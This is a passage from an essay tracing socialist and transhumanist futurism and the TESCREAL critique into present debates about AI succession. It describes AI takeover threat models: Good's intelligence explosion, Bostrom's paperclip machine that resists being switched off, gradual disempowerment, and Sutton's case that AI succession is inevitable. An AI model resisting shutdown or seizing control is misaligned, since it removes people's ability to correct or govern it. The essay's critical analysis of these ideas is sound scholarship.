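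The right to refuse is an important improvement, because compulsion made the American sterilisation laws so cruel. But that right is weaker if refusing means losing a job, and people who cannot afford enhancements gain little from being allowed to buy them. If enhancements were expensive and useful, the split that Bernal foresaw could follow income instead of taste, leaving behind many people who would have been glad to join.

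*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces a strand of futurism whose adherents call it "up wing" and see technology as a way out of the quarrel between left and right. It argues that this outlook has become highly influential in large technology companies and the American government. Bogdanov and Trotsky would have found the outlook very odd, since they thought a machine's effects depended on who owned it. Bernal is closer to it, since he compared governing a space colony to running a hotel.

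### The TESCREAL argument

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began to use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they think belong together. The first four are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to change the world faster than people can understand. The other three are Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future.

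Gebru and Torres published their full argument in April 2024. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they write that the thinking behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". AI companies usually use "AGI" to mean a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. The argument depends on three premises: that the TESCREAL movements descend from eugenics, that they have kept its attitudes, and that this makes their plans for AI suspect.

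Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that eugenics came in two waves. The first began with Galton, declined in the 1970s and worked by influencing who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the other movements in the bundle share this ancestry because they are closely connected with transhumanism.

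The later part of this lineage is well supported. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s and became leading figures in the movements that followed. Effective altruism also owes a great deal to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give much more to those who are starving. The connection between Huxley and the Extropians is the weakest, because they shared the word "transhumanism" and some of his hopes but favored free markets over the planning he had wanted.

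Globaia also wrongly states that Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. His essay came out two years before he took office. This doesn't help his defenders much, because he had been active in the society since the 1930s.

Gebru and Torres's evidence about attitudes is more recent and more damaging. It includes mailing-list messages from 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom had written on the same list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the message in 2023, but in the Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres complains that Bostrom did not withdraw the claim itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism also tested a system for scoring people that, according to a former member of the movement, took points off anyone with an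 IQ below 120.

Torres also quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's future, because less intellectual people might have more children. Haldane had given much the same warning about "undermen" in 1927. But Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising, and that evolution was so slow that other developments would overtake it. The quotation shows that he took an old eugenic worry seriously enough to list it, but it wrongly suggests that he thought the danger was pressing.

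Recent critics have taken this premise further. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that when these movements promise to save humanity, their idea of "Man" leaves out black and marginalised people. Trotsky's use of "man" also raised the question of whom the word includes. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) reviews a book that traces the legacy of eugenics in AI systems and describes them as engines of discrimination. Such discrimination would be harmful whether or not the systems' designers knew of transhumanism.

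**Plans for AI.** The third premise depends partly on companies' motives. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks these ideas help explain why companies set out to build AGI in particular. For example, Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on threats to human survival, gave DeepMind early support. Gebru and Torres add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because a test needs a defined purpose. They recommend building systems with limited, well-defined uses. They also argue that companies use talk of distant catastrophe to avoid responsibility for present harm.

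Some of this is persuasive, but the history of eugenics adds little to it. Whether engineers can test a general-purpose system well enough does not depend on Galton's opinions. Nor does the point about responsibility, which depends on what companies have done.

Neither Torres's essay nor Jaiswal's and Globaia's summaries of the 2024 paper mention Haldane, Bernal or the Russian cosmists. Torres names Huxley as the eugenicist among the early transhumanists. The "C" in TESCREAL stands for modern cosmism, which Globaia dates to Goertzel's manifesto. Anyone who applies the charge to the socialists is therefore extending the argument or testing it.

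### Left futurism and the "bungle"

James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in 2023. They accept some of the criticisms, especially of the billionaires involved, but call the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory that links very different philosophies. They say that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that the left needs its own futurism. In July 2025 they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" on the podcast Bungacast.

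"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for Gebru and Torres's argument, which describes people who openly belong to several movements at once and doesn't require a secret plan. But Hughes and Sennesh are right about the progressive wing of transhumanism. According to a newsletter from IEET (2026), Hughes has recently been discussing universal basic income, progressive taxes, sovereign wealth funds and wider democratic control of AI. These are mostly ways to share what machines produce, and they have more in common with the short working day on Bogdanov's Mars than with its blood exchange.

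Other writers on the left have returned to Bernal. The Guardian's *The left needs its own version of techno-optimism* groups him with Marx and the feminist Shulamith Firestone, who hoped in 1970 that artificial wombs would help to free women. It credits him with popularising the idea of people living virtual lives without their bodies, as in the film *The Matrix*. The brains Bernal imagined, however, act on the real world through telescopes and mechanical arms. Leftists who want to claim him as an ancestor also have to decide how to deal with his idea of a human zoo.

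Ozy Brennan agrees with Torres more than the title of the reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, suggests. Brennan grants that the label helps explain assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

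But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan adds that the critics often present a disagreement about facts as one about values. People who think AI could wipe out humanity within thirty years will worry about it more than people who think it can't, whatever they believe about future generations.

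Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres do not claim everyone working on AGI subscribes to these ideologies, only that the ideologies drive the race. DAIR also quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and those who want to speed up AI have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". This is a fair answer to people who point to quarrels between the movements, since rivals can want the same thing, but a weaker answer to Brennan's effective altruist, who may not want that future. Torres also defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, which would include someone who gives money to prevent malaria, cares about people in the distant future and has no wish to alter the human body.

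Torres also compares transhumanism to religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres, who grew up an evangelical Christian, recalls that transhumanism once filled "a religion-shaped hole" and now describes themself as an "ardent apostate". Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The God-builders around Gorky and Lunacharsky had done so 25 years earlier and willingly called it religion. None of this shows whether their hopes were reasonable, since people can have religious feelings about a practical project.

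### A Communist in the family tree

Including Haldane among transhumanism's forerunners makes its history more left-wing but no less eugenic. He was a future Communist and a critic of eugenic laws, which may weaken the critics' case that transhumanism is simply a disguise for far-right racism, but he never gave up eugenics altogether.

Bernal's work is better evidence against the claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics. He preferred surgery to breeding, so the ideas that passed from him through Stapledon and Clarke to Dyson owe little to Galton. But his human zoo suggests that contempt for less intellectual people doesn't depend on a theory of heredity. Critics who are worried by that contempt should look for it directly, because a history of eugenics will miss people who acquired it some other way.

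"Anglo-American" looks too narrow a description of the origins of eugenics once the Russian writers are included. Krementsov (2018), in *Science of the Future*, describes how the physician Vasilii Florinskii took up the improvement of humankind in Russia at the same time as Galton in England, with neither aware of the other's work. Serebrovsky and Tsiolkovsky later had their own selective schemes. Fedorov, however, wanted to exclude nobody, so knowing that someone was a cosmist is very little help in working out whom they would exclude.

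Critics could widen the charge to include the left, but it would then cover much that they presumably want to keep, including Beveridge's welfare state and the clinics where Marie Stopes gave poor women contraceptives. Few people would distrust a pension or a contraceptive because a supporter of eugenics had promoted it. They would ask what the pension pays and whether the woman is free to refuse the contraceptive, and transhumanist proposals should be judged in the same way.

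### When an origin is evidence

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Galton developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression while studying heredity. Researchers now use them to show that an algorithm discriminates against black people, and the origin of these ideas does not make the results less sound.

The origin of a belief matters when someone has no other reason to hold it. The British psychologist Cyril Burt reported a correlation of 0.771 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart, where 1 would be a perfect match. The figure stayed the same to three decimal places as his sample grew from 21 pairs to 53, which is so unlikely that many psychologists decided he had made up some of his data. Anyone who had relied on Burt's figures to conclude that intelligence was strongly inherited then had to find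 a better reason or give up the belief. Discrediting his data did not show that the belief was false, and later studies of separated twins supported it with correlations of around 0.7, although critics point out that such twins often grew up in similar homes.

The same reasoning applies to transhumanism. Statistics on births and test scores can settle whether the less able were outbreeding everyone else, whatever Haldane or Bostrom believed. Haldane's prejudices would be a good reason to doubt the idea if Bostrom had relied on Haldane's authority for it. Whether a brain could survive the replacement of its cells, or whether a longer life would be better, depends even less on who first raised the question.

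The critics' own ideas can also be traced to earlier sources. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of utopia and apocalypse to religious and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if the post is right about where Torres got the comparison, Torres's claims about Silicon Valley could still be true.

History is more useful when the issue is whom to trust. People who build powerful technology often ask the public to believe that they will use it for everyone's benefit. Outsiders usually can't check this in advance, so it is reasonable to ask whose interests those people have ignored before. Messages that living members of a movement wrote in 1996 are useful evidence about that, and what they have said since is better evidence. Haldane's opinions in 1927 are very weak evidence about them unless they hold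 the same opinions.

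## How these visions compare with arguments about dangerous AI

In the books of 1908 to 1929, the beings that surpass present humanity are altered humans or, in *Red Star*, Martians who closely resemble humans. Machines remain tools. On Bogdanov's Mars they help to add up hours of labour, but people choose their jobs. Haldane's tidal engines destroy the Earth only because people keep running them. In Bernal's mechanised human, a brain that once had a human body controls the mechanical arms and telescopes. Present-day arguments about AI risk start from the possibility that AI more capable than people could escape their control or displace them. The socialists hardly discuss this, because the machines in their books have no goals of their own.

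### How near Bernal came

Bernal expected chemists to create living material and improve on nature's. He wrote that artificial life would be "ancillary to human activity and not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes". His reason was impatience, though readers today may take this as an early rule for containing a dangerous technology. He had just agreed with another writer in the To-day and To-morrow series that new life would take a very long time to evolve, and he saw no need to wait. He also didn't explain how anyone would prevent artificial life from evolving. Anything that copies itself with occasional errors will evolve if some of the errors help it to spread, as hospital bacteria did when they became resistant to antibiotics.

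Bernal's synthetic brain cells lead to something closer to an AI successor. As they replace the old tissue, humanity's biological heritage dwindles until it survives, if at all, as "some curious relic". The being that takes over has no human cells, but it began as a person, and somebody presumably wanted each replacement.

Bernal also warned that the dangers to humanity and its successors "will not decrease as their wisdom increases", because those who know more will want more and dare more. This anticipates the common argument that greater ability doesn't make an AI system safer. However, Bernal was thinking of successors who destroy themselves, and he described what they might do to unaltered people as self-defence.

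He also asked whether compound minds would keep merging until only one was left, or would multiply and come into conflict. He thought the distances in space favoured many minds. Writers on AI similarly ask whether one system will dominate or many will compete. This comparison holds because the problem is the same whether the minds are made of nerve cells or silicon.

Haldane lived long enough to think about actual computers. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could surpass its maker if it generated variations at random and kept the successful ones. Haldane published a short note, "The Mechanical Chess-Player", in the same journal a few months later. The subject suited him, since he had spent decades studying selection, the process Ashby was applying to machines. But a machine can win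 at chess without having goals outside the game, and the note came 29 years after he read *Daedalus* to the Heretics. It is no evidence that he had machine successors in mind in the 1920s.

### Writers who expected machines to take over

The idea of machine successors was already sixty years old when Haldane gave that talk. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to a letter that the Englishman Samuel Butler sent to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler had read Darwin and thought machines were developing much faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people were creating their "own successors" and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed people to fuel, repair and reproduce them. He ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine,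 though he may not have been serious.

In 1865 Butler took almost the opposite view and described machines as additions to the human body that make their owners more capable. Bernal similarly argued that an ape with a stone had already extended its body. Butler returned to the threat in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) and gave it an economic cause. People put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their own interest, so machines could gain the upper hand without anyone planning it. The people of Erewhon decide to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

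Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". His robots are artificial workers made of living material, and they do most of the work in the factory that produces them. After a scientist gives some of them more human feelings, they come to despise people and rebel. The humans trapped in the factory can bargain only with the formula without which the robots will die out. Taylor and Dorin think Čapek was the only writer in their survey who engaged seriously with human control over robots' reproduction. They also quote Bernal's sentence about artificial life, but he offers no method, so their judgement is fair.

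The socialists could have taken up the idea, since *R.U.R.* opened in London in April 1923 and a Russian adaptation reached the Leningrad stage in 1924. One likely reason they didn't is that the machines they knew were so simple. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that machinery before about 1940 had encouraged the belief that machines were limited to "extremely straightforward, possibly even to repetitive, jobs" (quoted as an epigraph in Gonçalves 2020, *Machines will think*).

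Another reason may have been political, since a Marxist who saw a machine ruling a worker's day looked for the owner behind it. *R.U.R.* can partly be read this way, because "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour and the revolt resembles a workers' rising. Looking for the owner is still useful, because the owners of AI can do great harm with systems that obey them perfectly. But it does not help with a machine that even its owner cannot control.

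Turing described such machines in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He argued that machines could learn from experience, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. They would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage, he said, citing *Erewhon*, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast the same year, he added that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

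I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained in 1965 how this might happen quickly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough". Bernal instead imagined a future in which people are docile.

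Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor that thinks twice as fast, that successor needs six months to design the next, and so on. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If each generation also needed three months of experiments and construction that faster thinking could not shorten, the pace would settle at about four generations a year, still a hundred times as fast as human breeding at 25 years a generation. Haldane's colonists spent more than ten thousand years adapting themselves to Venus, so everyone else had plenty of time to notice. People might not have that much warning of an intelligence explosion, and this is probably the largest practical difference between the two kinds of successor.

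### Whether cleverer beings are kinder

In Bogdanov's novel, Netti ends her speech against extermination by saying that "love is the highest expression of intelligence". If she is right, people have little to fear from a much cleverer successor. Nick Bostrom argued against this view in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). By intelligence he meant skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and he held that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it to make more, and it could destroy humanity without hating anyone. Sterni reasons similarly when he proposes to kill the people of Earth because the Martians need their land.

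The case for Bostrom's view is that a mind can use reasoning to work out how to get what it wants, but reasoning alone does not give it something to want. For example, if a programmer reverses the scoring rule in a chess program, the same search that used to find the best move will find the worst one just as efficiently.

A defender of Netti could reply that there are moral truths, and that a mind able to discover new physics would discover those too. But the mind would also have to care about what it found. A machine might understand why people object to cruelty and still have no interest in avoiding it. The defender could also argue that clever beings see the advantages of cooperation. They do when they need one another, but Butler expected his machines' kindness to last only while they depended on people.

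The socialist writers' own stories offer little support for Netti's view. Sterni is at least as clever as she is and reaches the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Haldane's colonists gain foresight but lose pity. Bernal expected mechanised humans to choose their feelings to suit the task, so they could switch off compassion when it interfered.

Bostrom's claim that a dangerous combination is possible does not show that it is likely. A language model learns from human writing and may pick up some human values from it. Experiments can test whether it does, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

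The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. According to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a summary of an interview he gave in September 2025, he holds that language models have no substantive goals beyond predicting the next piece of text. A reply on the website LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, calls it "absurd" to claim that such models have no goals and are not intelligent. Sutton's preferred method illustrates Bostrom's point well, because a programmer can attach the reward to almost anything and the same algorithm will learn to pursue it.

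### Heirs and strangers

Bernal's mechanised human dances, writes poetry and falls in love before entering the cylinder. An AI has no such past, so people who want to call it humanity's heir have to say what it inherits. The science-fiction writer John W. Campbell tried to do this in a 1932 story, quoted by Taylor and Dorin, in which the last two humans console themselves that "the children of men still live" because the machines will go on.

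Sutton defends a similar view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. But choosing an attitude doesn't settle whether AIs are more like offspring or strangers. Parents usually pass on a language, customs and some idea of how to behave, as well as life, and a machine could receive much of this or almost none.

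Sutton wants AI to inherit rather little from people. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that researchers should stop building human discoveries into AI and let agents make discoveries for themselves, as Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. This may be sound engineering advice, because programs that learn have often beaten programs full of expert rules. But it weakens the comparison with children, because an agent that had learned nothing from people would be their descendant only in the sense that they had built it. StationLM reports that Sutton also considers it critical to design good values and integrity into AI. He would then need to explain how designers can put in human values while leaving out human knowledge, when so much of human morality depends on knowing about human life.

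He also suggested at the conference that an AI "dies" when it stops running and revives when someone restores the power. China Daily's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reports his suggestion that people might one day rebuild human minds digitally after death. Fedorov hoped to bring his ancestors back to life, and digital resurrection would face the same difficulty as his version, because engineers who can restart one copy of a mind can also restart a second copy.

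Journalists have begun to call the belief that AI should take humanity's place "AI successionism". Sigal Samuel, quoted in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), wrote in Vox that successionists think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world "even if that means we go extinct". Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL argument, objects that the term hides a larger group, who reject replacement by AI but want posthumans to take over. They expect these posthumans to be "extensions of us", or transformed versions of present humans. By this division, Bernal belongs to the larger group.

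Torres reasonably regards both outcomes as a threat to the present species, but the difference between them matters a great deal to the individuals involved. Somebody who enters Bernal's cylinder has perhaps agreed to it and may survive in some form, unlike somebody whom a machine replaces. Whether the keepers used to be human matters much less to a person who refuses to change and ends up in the human zoo.

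### Whether anyone could stop it

Bernal expected most people to leave the altered minority alone until it was "too late for them to do anything about it". Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could similarly lose their influence over the main systems of society through "incremental AI development", without a sudden takeover. Governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. People who have lost economic influence then find it harder to win political protection.

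Countries that live on oil are a rough comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to accompany less democratic government. One of his explanations was that rulers who can sell oil don't need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. If the comparison holds, voters should secure their rights before AI provides most of the government's revenue.

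The gradual scenario resembles Bernal's in that a comfortable population gives up power in small steps and cannot take it back. But Bernal's scientists know what they are doing, at least by the time they manage the human zoo. In the gradual scenario, each company and ministry may adopt AI for good reasons of its own, without anyone intending or wanting the outcome. Butler's account in *Erewhon* is closer to this than Bernal's.

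*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI will keep progressing while people lose power. The objection has some force, because millions of people who lost their jobs would still have votes for a while and might use them to interrupt that progress. Bernal likewise thought that a severe crisis could hand victory to the opponents of machines. Yet an interruption in one country might only move the work to another, so the gradual scenario is still dangerous, though less certain.

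Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so people will not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will, in time, "gain resources and power".

The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful. Countries with no common government have agreed to restrict profitable technologies, as they did in 1987 with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals had substitutes and gave nobody a military advantage. As for power, the cleverest people have seldom ruled, and Soviet geneticists could not even protect their own subject from Lysenko. Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would exceed people by far more than one person exceeds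 another, and that chimpanzees do not govern humans. This is a good answer if somebody builds such a machine and lets it act freely, but the dispute is about whether anyone should.

Unlike Bernal, who only wrote about the future he expected, Sutton is also helping to bring about what he predicts. In July 2026 he left the programmer John Carmack's company to start his own laboratory, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. A human brain uses roughly the same amount of power.

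Others in the industry sound less enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," this person said, but they thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and feared the alternative was death. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions "leave little room for human self-determination". Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, uses the new word "handoverism" for the idea that people will, or should, give AI control "gently, and by choice". He would prefer billions of AIs that work for eight billion people.

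One of the arrangements Parekh lists is a "Parliament of Angels", in which the angels would be rulers. Bernal also used the word "angels", but for the remote sense organs of his compound minds, which are instruments that obey a human mind.

Governments have started to respond in general terms. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The agreement he wants would include human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Such an agreement would contradict the first step of Sutton's argument, if governments could enforce it.

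Trotsky might have recognised the aim of slowing the competition between companies to build AI that none of them can reliably control. He wanted people to bring every blind process that governed their lives under conscious control, and this competition is a good example of one. Most of the people who now want to slow it don't share his plans for the human body, and many would dislike his politics, but they share his belief that a society can decide the direction of its technology. Sutton's argument and the insider's resignation are incompatible with that belief, so in this respect they are further from the socialists than the opponents of AI succession are.

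Burnham's appeal uses "humans" as broadly as Trotsky's chapter uses "man". A dictator in full control of a powerful AI would satisfy Burnham's wording, and Russell's warning about dominant groups in *Icarus* would apply to that dictator unchanged.

### What would be lost

People who argue for welcoming AI successors often treat life as one long project in which humanity is a stage. Shapiro (2026) explains this view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, though he says he "used to believe this" and no longer does. He begins with the physicist Max Tegmark, who distinguished organisms fixed by their genes, humans who can also learn, and machines that could redesign their own minds and bodies. Elon Musk has suggested that carbon-based life may be a "bootloader" for silicon-based life, a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to a larger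 one. Shapiro reports that Dan Faggella, who writes about AI, goes further and holds that people are morally obliged to create a better species and make way for it.

Shapiro thinks Tegmark's model is hard to fault as a description, because nothing in science requires humans to remain superior to machines. Sterni could have agreed. But the model shows at most that superior machines are possible. Faggella also needs a reason why the living should give way to them, and his is very close to Sterni's, that there is one Life in the universe and its highest form should be given room. In both arguments, individuals matter mainly for what they contribute to a larger process, so the resemblance is not a product of hindsight. Bogdanov can't have been thinking of AI, but he had seen that this reasoning can be used to justify replacing the living.

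Netti answers that nobody can replace a distinct kind of life. This is a strong argument against a paper-clip maker, which would leave nothing of human culture. It would be harder to use against an AI that had read every surviving book and could continue every tradition, and people would have to rely instead on their right not to be killed.

Even if nobody were killed, a universe full of machines that feel nothing would contain no happiness, however much they built. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society of great economic and technological achievement in which no one is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything, so handing the world to machines on the assumption that they would enjoy it would be an enormous risk.

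Bernal had considered the same prospect quite calmly. He wrote that in the last stage of his scheme "consciousness itself may end or vanish", and added that this might be an end or a beginning. For most purposes it would surely be an end, because curiosity was his main reason for wanting successors, and a discovery can't satisfy curiosity if nobody is aware of making it.

A successor that was both conscious and morally better than people would avoid this loss. Samuel defines successionists as people who want to hand over the world to AIs because AIs could become "our moral superiors". But such beings would presumably not want the world if taking it meant that people had to die. They would be more likely to leave humanity alone, or to ask first. If the handover has to end in human extinction, that is a reason to doubt that the successor is morally superior.

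Butler supposed that people might be "better off" as the machines' domestic animals than they were in his own time, and a kindly AI might well keep people healthier and safer than they have ever kept themselves. But they could have as little control over their lives as pet dogs, many of which live pleasantly but have no say in where they live, whether they breed, or when they are put down.
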